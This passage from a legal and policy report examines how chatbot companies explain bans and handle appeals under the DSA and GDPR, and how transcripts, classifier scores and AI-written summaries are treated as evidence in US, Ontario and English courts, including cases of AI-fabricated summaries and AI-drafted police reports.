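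The user's explanation can supply facts missing from the transcript. For example, a brother may have been using the account, the threat may have been a song lyric, or the user may have retracted it in another chat. The explanation isn't proof, but the reviewer can often check it. A user who says they were writing a novel will usually have left some trace of characters and a plot.

The appeal needs a different reviewer, because the first one has already committed to an answer. Even experts with the evidence in front of them tend to follow a suggested answer, so the new reviewer should form a provisional view before seeing the score, the summary or the first reviewer's reasoning.

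OpenAI promises less than this. After an appeal it "may reassess, considering any additional information you provide", according to its moderation page. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 was firmer, stating that a human agent reviewed appeals against account terminations. Neither document specifies whether the reviewer is new to the case or opens the transcript. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the company denied the man's appeal in August 2025 and reversed itself a day later without explaining either decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the second review was more thorough or just reached a different result.

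### What a user can contest

In September 2026, Meta shut down the Facebook and Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault, of Toronto. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian press reports, reports that Meta's only explanation was that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", which gave her no specific accusation to answer. Within minutes of her appeal, Meta told her that the case was closed and that she couldn't appeal again.

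A category name is only a little better. A user who learns that the problem was "violence" can search old chats for the cause. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that people banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in and export their data. But the user may not find the message, or may defend the wrong one in the appeal.

| What the company discloses | What the user can contest | What the disclosure may cost |
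|---|---|---|
| A category, such as "violence" | Little beyond a general denial, or a claim that someone else used the account | Almost nothing |
| The rule and the conversation | Whether the rule applies, and what the rest of the conversation shows | An abuser learns which conversation the company detected |
| The passage and how the reviewer read it | A misreading, a quotation, a joke or a later retraction | Private text may reach someone who shares the user's email, and an abuser learns what to reword |
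| The score and threshold | Whether the software applied its own settings correctly | An abuser can adjust messages until they score just below the threshold |
| The name of whoever reported the user | Whether the report was malicious | The user may retaliate |

In most cases, the company should disclose the passage to the user, who wrote it. Anthropic already makes banned users log in to reach its appeal form, so it could display the text there instead of emailing it. A fraud ring might learn something from the passage, which justifies some exceptions but doesn't justify withholding it from a novelist. The case for disclosure doesn't extend to the names of people who report users. If OpenAI had banned Doe's former boyfriend after her report in November and told him who had sent it, she could have been in more danger.

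### Reasons and complaints under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services moderate what users provide. Article 17 requires a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when a provider suspends or terminates an account because of illegal content or content that breaks its terms. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), the statement must contain:

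- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- the law or contract term the provider relied on, and why the content breaks it
- where applicable, how the provider used automated means, including whether they detected the content
- the ways in which the user can challenge the decision

The statement must be precise enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively, so the single word "violence" probably wouldn't be enough. The duty doesn't apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, to users whose contact details the provider doesn't have, or to certain official orders.

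Husovec (2024) points out in *Fair Moderation Process* that software may write the statement. The provider must name the person who reported the content only where this is "strictly necessary", which for Husovec depends on whether the user needs the name to mount a defence. A user accused of infringing a trademark needs to know whose trademark it is, but one accused of uploading images of child abuse usually doesn't need to know who reported the images.

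Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. The provider must handle complaints diligently and give a reasoned decision. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, which the provider may not take "solely on the basis of automated means". The article doesn't expressly require a different reviewer or a full reading of the transcript. A company could have a person supervise software that rereads summaries and argue that it had complied, but it would struggle to show that it had handled the complaint diligently.

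Even the largest services have complied unevenly. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* found that auditors gave more negative opinions on the content moderation duties, especially complaint handling under Article 20, than on any others.

### Whether the DSA covers a private chat

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. Article 20 applies only to online platforms, which also disseminate that information to the public, and it exempts most small firms.

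On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which will bring duties such as risk assessments and independent audits from January 2027. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, so it doesn't settle whether a user can complain about a ban over a private chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it "remains to be seen" whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

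Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT counts as hosting users' prompts because people expect to return to their stored conversations. But they find that only custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build and can publish, meet the test for an online platform. On this reading, a user OpenAI bans for a threat in a private chat has a right to reasons under Article 17 but no right to complain under Article 20, while a user banned over a published GPT has both rights.

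Other scholars argue that a chatbot is not a hosting service, because the model produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the user still provides the prompt. Their reply is strongest for bans, which are usually based on what the user wrote.

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't clearly said which decisions users can appeal under the EU Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services it covers and tells users they may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, without specifying which. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the DSA.

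### Access, correction and automated decisions

A user in the EU can also rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies whether or not a chatbot counts as a platform. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that personal data includes opinions and assessments about a person, in that case an examiner's comments on an exam script. A label, score or summary attached to a user's account is therefore very likely to be personal data, and the user can ask for it. The company may withhold details to protect other people, such as whoever reported the user.

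For automated decisions covered by Article 22, the user is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court ruled that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied. A company that considers this information a trade secret must submit it to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) connects the right to an explanation with Article 25, which requires companies to build data protection into their systems from the start.

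Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data, for instance by adding a statement. If a summary lists the man as the owner of a rifle but the transcript shows that it belongs to his brother, the man has a strong case for correction.

An inference is harder to correct. European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that the right to correction covers profiles and scores as well as the data used to make them. But in their example, software places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease, and that profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never develops it, because the profile only gives a probability. The patient may still add a statement to the record.

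A violence score of 0.93 could likewise be a correct record of what the classifier produced, even if the man meant no harm. He could ask the company to add that he withdrew the threat. The sentence "The user intends to kill his former manager" is easier to challenge, because it presents a guess as a fact. Under *Nowak*, accuracy also depends on why a company holds the data, so the same label might be inaccurate if kept to identify dangerous people but accurate if kept to log the software's output. How courts would apply this to chatbots is uncertain. A correction also doesn't automatically lift a ban.

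Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the user can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Losing access to a chatbot may not be significant enough for most people, but it could be for someone whose work depends on the account.

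A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if an employee clicks "confirm". In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. The comparison isn't exact, because in that case one company produced the score and another acted on it, whereas a chatbot company usually does both.

An older case is closer to an appeal decided on a label. Biltgen (2024), a judge at the Court, recalls that Spain refused visas to relatives of EU citizens solely because of alerts in a shared database, without knowing the reasons for them. The Court found the refusals unjustified. The free movement rules it applied don't bind a chatbot company, but Spain's officials made the same mistake as a reviewer who upholds a ban without opening the transcript.

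In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR's rules on access requests and automated decisions, so users should check the wording in force before relying on them.

### How many appeals succeed

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as Anthropic reported for the previous six months. The earlier figures in the table come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025).

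| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals roughly tripled in 2026. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate, its appeal reviewers may have become more generous, or the mix of bans may have changed. The company also bans people for signing up from unsupported countries, and the totals don't separate those bans from bans over conversations.

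OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government data requests and child safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes data on EU complaints in separate files.

Social media companies reverse their decisions more often. Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals do they work* calculates that very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025, or 17.7 million of 45.3 million. Automattic's *Report Appeals* shows that Tumblr approved 43% of appeals from EU users in the first half of 2025, or 52% when duplicates are excluded. Many of these complaints concern single posts, which a reviewer can read in seconds, so the figures are a poor benchmark for chatbot bans.

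### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received about one appeal for every 29 bans. The number of wrongful bans depends on what happened in the other 28 cases. If the company never reverses a correct ban,

wrongful bans = overturned bans / (*a* × *s*)

where *a* is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and *s* is the share of their appeals that succeed. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes, or 0.37% of its bans. If they appealed only as often as everyone else, about 3.5% of the time, and always won, it made about 1.2 million, or 10.6%. If a fifth of them appealed and half of those won, it made 420,000, or 3.7%. The published figures fit all three. (They are also approximate because some appeals concern bans from an earlier period.)

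*s* is smaller when appeal reviewers make the same error as the first reviewer. A company that decides appeals from the original summaries will reverse fewer bans, and its low reversal rate will make its first decisions look more accurate than they were.

A high overturn rate can also mislead. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under Article 21 of the DSA, covers six social media services and no chatbots, and its decisions don't bind the companies. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that the centre overturned more than three quarters of the decisions it ruled on. That share includes default rulings for users whose platforms hadn't sent the disputed content, which give the user a remedy but aren't evidence that the platform was wrong. YouTube had sent no content, and by the end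 of August 2025 the centre had decided only 29 of more than 340 eligible YouTube disputes.

As with referrals, a company could estimate its error rate by having independent readers judge transcripts from a random sample of all its bans, including those that nobody appealed. It would have to mix in some conversations that didn't lead to a ban, so that the readers couldn't guess the first decision. If they disagreed with 15 of 300 bans, the Wilson interval for the share of bans they would reject would be about 3% to 8%, much narrower than the range Anthropic's appeal figures allow.

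## Using or challenging these records in court

Suppose the man who complained about his former manager is tried for making threats, and the manager sues the chatbot company for failing to warn anyone. In the criminal trial, the prosecutor has to prove what the man wrote, and the proper evidence is the transcript, since a summary can only repeat or misstate it. In the lawsuit, the manager has to prove what the company knew. If a reviewer read a summary and closed the case, that summary may be the most important document in the lawsuit, even if half of it was false.

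Lawsuits over violence by chatbot users often depend on what the company knew. In one suit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

| Fact to prove | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| The man threatened his manager | The transcript |
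| He took the threat back | The transcript, including later conversations |
| The company's software labelled the threat as violent that night | The company's log of labels, with the time of each |
| A reviewer read that he had a rifle | The summary as it stood that day, and a log of who opened it |
| A reviewer knew about the retraction | A log showing that the reviewer opened the later messages |

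Federal judges in the US use the Federal Rules of Evidence to decide what a jury may see. State courts have their own rules, which are mostly similar. *Doe* and *Raine* began in a California state court, and a federal court in California is hearing lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge.

### Relevance, prejudice and context

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Most titles, scores and summaries of the conversation at issue would meet that standard, but some can fail it because of their dates. A title that first appeared in September is irrelevant to what a reviewer knew in August, which is the problem with the titles in *Doe*.

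A record's relevance can also depend on another fact. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, gives an example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. A statement offered to prove somebody's state of mind matters only if that person heard it. So a manager who offers a summary to prove what a reviewer knew needs some evidence that the reviewer opened it. A negligence claim may require only that the company should have known, so an unread flag could still be relevant.

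A judge may exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Scores are the most vulnerable to this objection because jurors who see "violence: 0.90" may take it as a 90% chance that the man is dangerous, when the real chance could be closer to one in 1,100, as in the earlier calculation. A title like "Lethal insulin dose" could also unfairly prejudice the jury in a nurse's trial. The objection is stronger if the transcript is available, because the judge can consider whether better evidence would prove the same point.

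The objection is weaker when the record is evidence of what the company knew. The judge can then admit the record and instruct the jurors not to use it as evidence of what the user did, though they may not be able to keep the two uses separate.

Under Rule 106, if one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require the introduction of any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness the jury should consider at the same time. Since December 2023, this has applied even to material that would otherwise be hearsay. A prosecutor who read out the late-night threat would probably have to let the jury see the next morning's retraction too. The defence could make the same argument for ChatGPT's replies when the police have only the user's messages, if someone still has the replies.

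### Hearsay and business records

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove what it asserts. Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts, so a classifier's label generally isn't one. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map pin that Google Earth placed and labelled automatically was not hearsay. The court added that the pin would be hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it.

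By that reasoning, a title that ChatGPT wrote isn't hearsay, but the same title may be if the user typed it, so whoever offers the title as evidence needs to know who wrote it.

A summary has two layers, the summary itself and the message it reports. For example, a summary might say "The user owns a rifle". The prosecutor can prove the man's underlying message, because his own words are not hearsay when the prosecutor uses them against him. The manager can also use the sentence, because the manager is only showing that the reviewer read it. But if the company wanted to prove that the man owned a rifle, his message would be hearsay and the company would need an exception.

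Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks it is a mistake to leave machines out of the definition of hearsay. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin would extend the definition to statements by AI and let the existing exceptions determine which ones a jury hears. Furman's committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because its usual remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a model. Both have a point, but courts already exclude plenty of human hearsay because the speaker isn't there to answer questions.

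The exception for business records, Rule 803(6), matters most for what employees write. Suppose a reviewer notes, "Threat not credible, no referral." The manager can use the note against the company as a statement by its employee. If the company offers the note in its own defence, the company has to show that someone with knowledge made it at about the time, and that making such notes was a regular part of the business. The manager can then argue that the note is untrustworthy, for example if the reviewer copied it from a summary without opening the transcript and so had knowledge only of the summary.

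A company can't easily use the business records exception for records it creates for a lawsuit. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as an ordinary business record because its main use was in litigation. Summaries that a company's lawyers order after an attack would face the same objection.

### Authentication

The court in the Google Earth case treated doubts about the machine's accuracy as a matter for the rules on authentication. Under Rule 901, the party offering an item needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims it is. A witness who took a screenshot of a title could provide that evidence. For a score, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party describe the system that produced it and show that the system gives accurate results. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify this in writing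 instead of appearing at trial.

A certificate could establish that OpenAI's classifier gave a message a violence score of 0.93 at 11:41 pm, but not that the score was a good measure of danger. Furman's report describes the standard for authenticity as significantly lower than the one for reliability, and notes that the other side can still argue that certified output is unreliable.

Rule 901(b)(9) blurs that distinction by mentioning accuracy. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses what would happen if the rule were abolished. A memo to the committee had warned that this could disrupt the authentication of simpler machine output.

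### Originals and summaries

Under Rule 1002, a party normally needs the original to prove what a document contains. For electronic records, any printout that accurately reflects the data counts as an original. A printed transcript is therefore an original of the conversation, but a summary isn't, so the prosecutor can't use the summary to prove what the man wrote while the transcript exists. The manager can introduce the summary to prove what the reviewer read, because it is an original of that text.

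Rule 1006 makes an exception for records too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. A party can prove their contents with a summary if the records themselves would be admissible and the other side has had a chance to examine them. Since December 2024, the rule has expressly allowed the summary as evidence whether or not anyone has introduced the records.

A set of 1,300 agent transcripts, like the one METR examined, would be long enough to justify using a summary in court, but three weeks of complaints about a manager might not be. Courts also expect the summary to be accurate and free of argument, and they usually want testimony from someone who prepared or supervised it. An employee who only ran the summarization tool could not explain why the summary left out the retraction. The other side should search the transcripts for other omissions.

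### Proposed Rule 707

None of these rules was written with language models in mind. Rule 702 requires a party calling an expert witness to show that the expert's methods are reliable, but it isn't clear that the rule applies when a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert. Furman's committee tried to cover that situation with a new Rule 707.

The first version, which Bexis (2025) reproduces, covered "machine-generated evidence" and applied Rule 702's tests to it. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence. Under this version, a party that offers AI output without an expert, where Rule 702 would apply to a witness giving the same opinion, must establish that the output:

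- will help the judge or jury
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- is the product of reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

The party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. A judge could accept other proof only in "exceptional circumstances", and the party would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

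Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice (DOJ) dissenting, and the committee above it sent the rule back for further study in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated in May 2026 that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

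Supporters argue that the gap already affects trials. The American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that parties are presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that such output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

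The committee received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), and many were critical. As Proskauer reports, the DOJ argued that Rule 702 already covers AI and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. The American Association for Justice feared the rule would make routine evidence, such as location data and surveillance footage, harder to admit. Others objected to the cost of technical experts, whom a rich company can afford more easily than an injured person can.

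The narrower draft partly addresses the objection about routine evidence. The objection about cost is more serious, but without Rule 707, the person facing the AI output may have to pay for an expert to discredit it. The rule would put that burden on whoever offers the output.

Of the three kinds of record, a score would be the most likely to fall under Rule 707, because a witness who put a man's risk of violence at 93% would have to be an expert. Summarising a conversation doesn't take an expert, so the rule might not cover a title or a plain summary, though it probably would cover a risk rating in a summary. The rule shouldn't apply when the manager offers the record only to prove what the company was told, because then the record's reliability isn't at issue.

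The draft's explanatory note lists what a judge would consider, including whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce its output. A company that had tested its summariser only on recipes would have trouble showing that it had validated the system for safety review.

### Ontario and England

Ontario's draft rules would give judges more direct control over how a party uses AI. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that if a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, the court could require it to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts. If the court finds that a party has offered AI-generated material without disclosing its origin, it would presume the material inadmissible. The drafters have submitted the rules to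 the province's attorney general. As of the autumn, they expected a revised text in November 2026.

The drafters were particularly concerned about prompts. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, points out that asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues would produce a different answer from asking it to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. Telling a safety summariser to "list signs of danger" would likewise affect its summary. Parties could keep their prompts private, but the judge could then refuse to admit the output. A company that kept its instructions secret, as Anthropic did for its monitoring system, might therefore be unable to use the output as evidence in Ontario.

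Criminal courts in England and Wales start from nearly the opposite position, presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which invited views on the principle. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a proposed amendment that would require prosecutors to show that their software is reliable. The presumption suits summaries poorly because a language model can invent a rifle while running normally. Proof that the software was working therefore doesn't help a court decide whether the rifle exists.

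### How each side gets the transcript

In a US civil case, each side can use discovery to demand documents from the other before trial, as long as the documents are relevant and the burden is proportionate to the needs of the case. The judge in *Doe* ordered OpenAI to hand over one man's logs within four days. A plaintiff who needs to prove what the company knew should also request the labels and summaries as they stood at the time, and the logs of who opened them.

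Someone suing a user can ask the user for the chats. In a criminal case, the police can get a warrant, and prosecutors must give the defence any favourable evidence they hold. If the company sent the police only the user's half of the conversation, the defendant may have to recover the replies from the account, which a ban could make impossible, or subpoena the company.

The largest known order for chat logs came from a copyright case. In November 2025, New York magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to lawyers for The New York Times and other publishers. National Law Review's *Your ChatGPT Chats Are About to Become Evidence* (2025) reports that OpenAI objected because the users had no part in the dispute. The company had offered to search for the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. District judge Sidney Stein rejected that offer and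 upheld the order in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

Wang relied on three protections for users: the sample was far smaller than the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order limited how the lawyers could use the logs. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that Stein found this balance adequate. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

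Removing names may not be enough to protect users. National Law Review cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 shared chats, which contained email addresses, phone numbers and intimate details that could identify people.

These logs would be of little use for proving what one person wrote. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations and drew the sample at random, a particular conversation had a one in 1,000 chance of being included, and the lawyers couldn't easily tell whose it was. A safety case needs a complete, identified record of one account, which intrudes much more on that person but doesn't affect the other 900 million users. A large sample could help answer other questions, such as how often a classifier flags ordinary users.

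If the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts what providers can disclose about their users' messages, applies to chatbots, a private litigant may have to get the text of a conversation from the user instead of the company. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was deciding whether logs already before the court should stay secret, so another judge could reach a different conclusion about a demand for new ones.

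### What deletion destroys

OpenAI has said that it removes chats that users delete from its systems within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them. In May 2025 Wang ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. That duty ended in September 2025 for most new conversations.

If the man in the invented case deleted his chats out of embarrassment, the retraction would disappear along with the threat. A summary might survive in the company's case file, and Rule 1004 allows other evidence of a document's contents when the original is lost, unless the party offering that evidence destroyed the original in bad faith. The summary could become the main evidence of what he wrote, and nobody could check it against the chats. His lawyer could still object under Rule 403, and should ask for the summariser's test results.

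Parties must keep electronic evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a party loses evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can replace that evidence, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to repair the harm. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the missing text was unfavourable, require a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. Routine deletion before anyone foresaw a lawsuit usually carries no penalty.

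### Courts that used the text itself

In March 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery relied heavily on an executive's chats with ChatGPT in *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Krafton, a South Korean game publisher, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio met revenue targets. When the studio looked likely to do so, Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT how to avoid the payment. The court found that he "followed most of" its recommendations over the next month, including by preventing the studio from launching a game.

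The court quoted a long passage from the chats and compared three of the suggested strategies with what the chief executive then did. It ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio's head and extended the period for meeting the targets by more than eight months. The evidence was persuasive because the court had the full advice and could match it to the chief executive's actions, whereas a summary stating that he "discussed the payment with ChatGPT" would have been accurate but nearly useless as evidence.

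The public may soon be able to read the chats in the Tumbler Ridge case too. Corley ordered their release on 8 December 2026, with redactions for tactical and operational advice on weapons. She called OpenAI's request to seal everything "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the British Columbia government opposed it.

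Corley described ChatGPT's responses as a central issue. According to The Canadian Press, the magazine Mother Jones cited unnamed sources in reporting that the chatbot called an ammunition device the shooter had made "super cute". A log of only the shooter's messages would omit that response. The full logs should also help readers judge whether the account deserved its label, but readers need to check the dates, because messages from the second account, which she opened after the ban, aren't evidence of what OpenAI knew when it decided not to call the police.

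### Police reports drafted by AI

Some police forces already base official records on machine-written summaries. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that turns a camera's audio into a draft report. The officer edits the draft and signs it. The recording is like the conversation transcript in safety review, the draft is like the machine-made summary, and the signed report is like the reviewer's note.

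Little good evidence exists on how accurate AI-drafted police reports are. The best-known controlled trial, *No Man's Hand* by Adams and colleagues (2024), measured speed rather than accuracy, and found that the software didn't help officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, write reports faster. The evidence of errors is anecdotal. In 2024 prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police not to submit AI-drafted reports, and mentioned one that placed an officer at the scene who had not been there. In Heber City, Utah, a test draft in late 2025 included the claim that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background.

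The error about the frog probably did no harm, since nobody would believe it. The error about the absent officer is more worrying, because a tired colleague might miss it and sign the report. Without a study that compares drafts with recordings, nobody can tell how many plausible errors have reached court.

Such a study needs the first drafts. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One did not keep them. It also reported that an Axon product manager had described this as deliberate, to spare customers disclosure problems. California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, now requires police to keep first drafts. Utah's SB 180 dates from 2025.

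| Requirement | California SB 524 | Utah SB 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report states that AI wrote all or part of it and names the program | The report carries a disclaimer that it contains AI-generated content |
| The officer's confirmation | The officer signs to confirm having reviewed it and that the facts are true | The author certifies having read it and checked its accuracy |
| First draft | The agency keeps it for as long as the final report | No requirement to keep it |
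| Audit trail | It identifies who used the AI and which recordings the AI used | None required |

Under Utah's law, a defence lawyer learns that AI helped write the report, but may not be able to tell which sentences the officer added or failed to correct. In California, the lawyer can compare the draft, the final report and the recording. If the draft and the report both contain a statement that the recording contradicts, the lawyer can ask how carefully the officer read the report before signing it. Under California's law, a draft is not the officer's own statement, so the lawyer cannot treat the machine's errors as the officer's lies.

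Neither law covers chatbot companies. A reviewer can send the police a machine-written summary without labelling it as one, and an officer may then copy it into a report that discloses only the officer's own use of AI.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

A false summary can also lead to a defamation suit. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. When the journalist asked for the full text, ChatGPT made up an entire complaint. Walters had nothing to do with the case and had never held a position at the foundation (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). He sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in January 2024 the judge let the case proceed.

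OpenAI won in May 2025. Judge Tracie Cason found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong, he had the real complaint, and he soon found out that the accusation was false. The judge also found that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and Walters conceded he had suffered no actual damages.

According to the judgment, ChatGPT summarised the complaint accurately when the journalist pasted in passages from it. When he gave it a link instead, it first replied that it couldn't open the link, then produced the false summary. A safety summariser that fails to load a transcript could make the same mistake, so its operators should make sure it returns an error instead of a summary.

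The decision would help a company less if it sent the police a false summary of a user's chats. The police would have reason to take the summary as fact, might never see the transcript, and could arrest someone because of it. The law often protects people who report a suspected crime in good faith, but that protection can fail if they were reckless about the truth. The user's lawyer would ask whether anyone had opened the transcript before sending the summary.

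## Safeguards in the case file and the review procedure

A company can answer that lawyer's question only if its case file records what the reviewer opened and when. Some changes to the file and the order of work would also make a wrong decision less likely. Most of the evidence for these changes is by analogy from medicine, and some comes from studies of shoppers and students. Nobody appears to have tested them on people who review chatbot conversations.

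### A quotation behind every claim

A company can instruct its summariser to follow each claim with an exact supporting quotation and its message number. Software can then search that message and reject the quotation if it isn't there. This costs very little and catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show that a genuine quotation supports the claim.

Current models often fail at that last step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 invented clinical questions from four medical guidelines and back each claim with a quotation. Eleven of the models attached a genuine quotation to more than 90% of their claims. But genuine quotations fully supported their claims only 34% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 made 645 claims with genuine quotations, which fully supported 244 of the claims, partly supported 399 and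 did not support two.

Usually the claim contained a detail that the quotation lacked. In one example, the model wrote that a pregnant patient should start aspirin at 12 weeks, while the quotation recommended aspirin without mentioning when to start. A safety summariser could similarly write "The user has access to his brother's rifle" and quote "My brother owns a rifle."

Many of the missing details were elsewhere in the guidelines. When another model searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37% to 85%. So when a quotation supports only part of a claim, the summary may still be right, and the rest of the transcript is worth checking. Most models also did better when told that their quotations must cover every point, but some claims still lacked full support.

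Citations to whole documents have a similar problem. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tested AI agents on biomedical research questions, 37% of the genuine citations supported the claim and 47% partly supported it. The rest pointed to the wrong paper. A citation also isn't good evidence that the model used the source. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), researchers replaced facts in the source passages, and some models still gave the original answers from memory. The four larger models in the study cited passages for 89–100% of those answers, although those passages now contained different facts.

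Reviewers may also trust a citation without checking it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, and less after checking the citations. Highlighting the evidence can also lead people to trust an answer without checking it. In an experiment in *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model's answers were right. Highlighted facts cut their average time from 62 to 47 seconds, but the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 72% to 55%.

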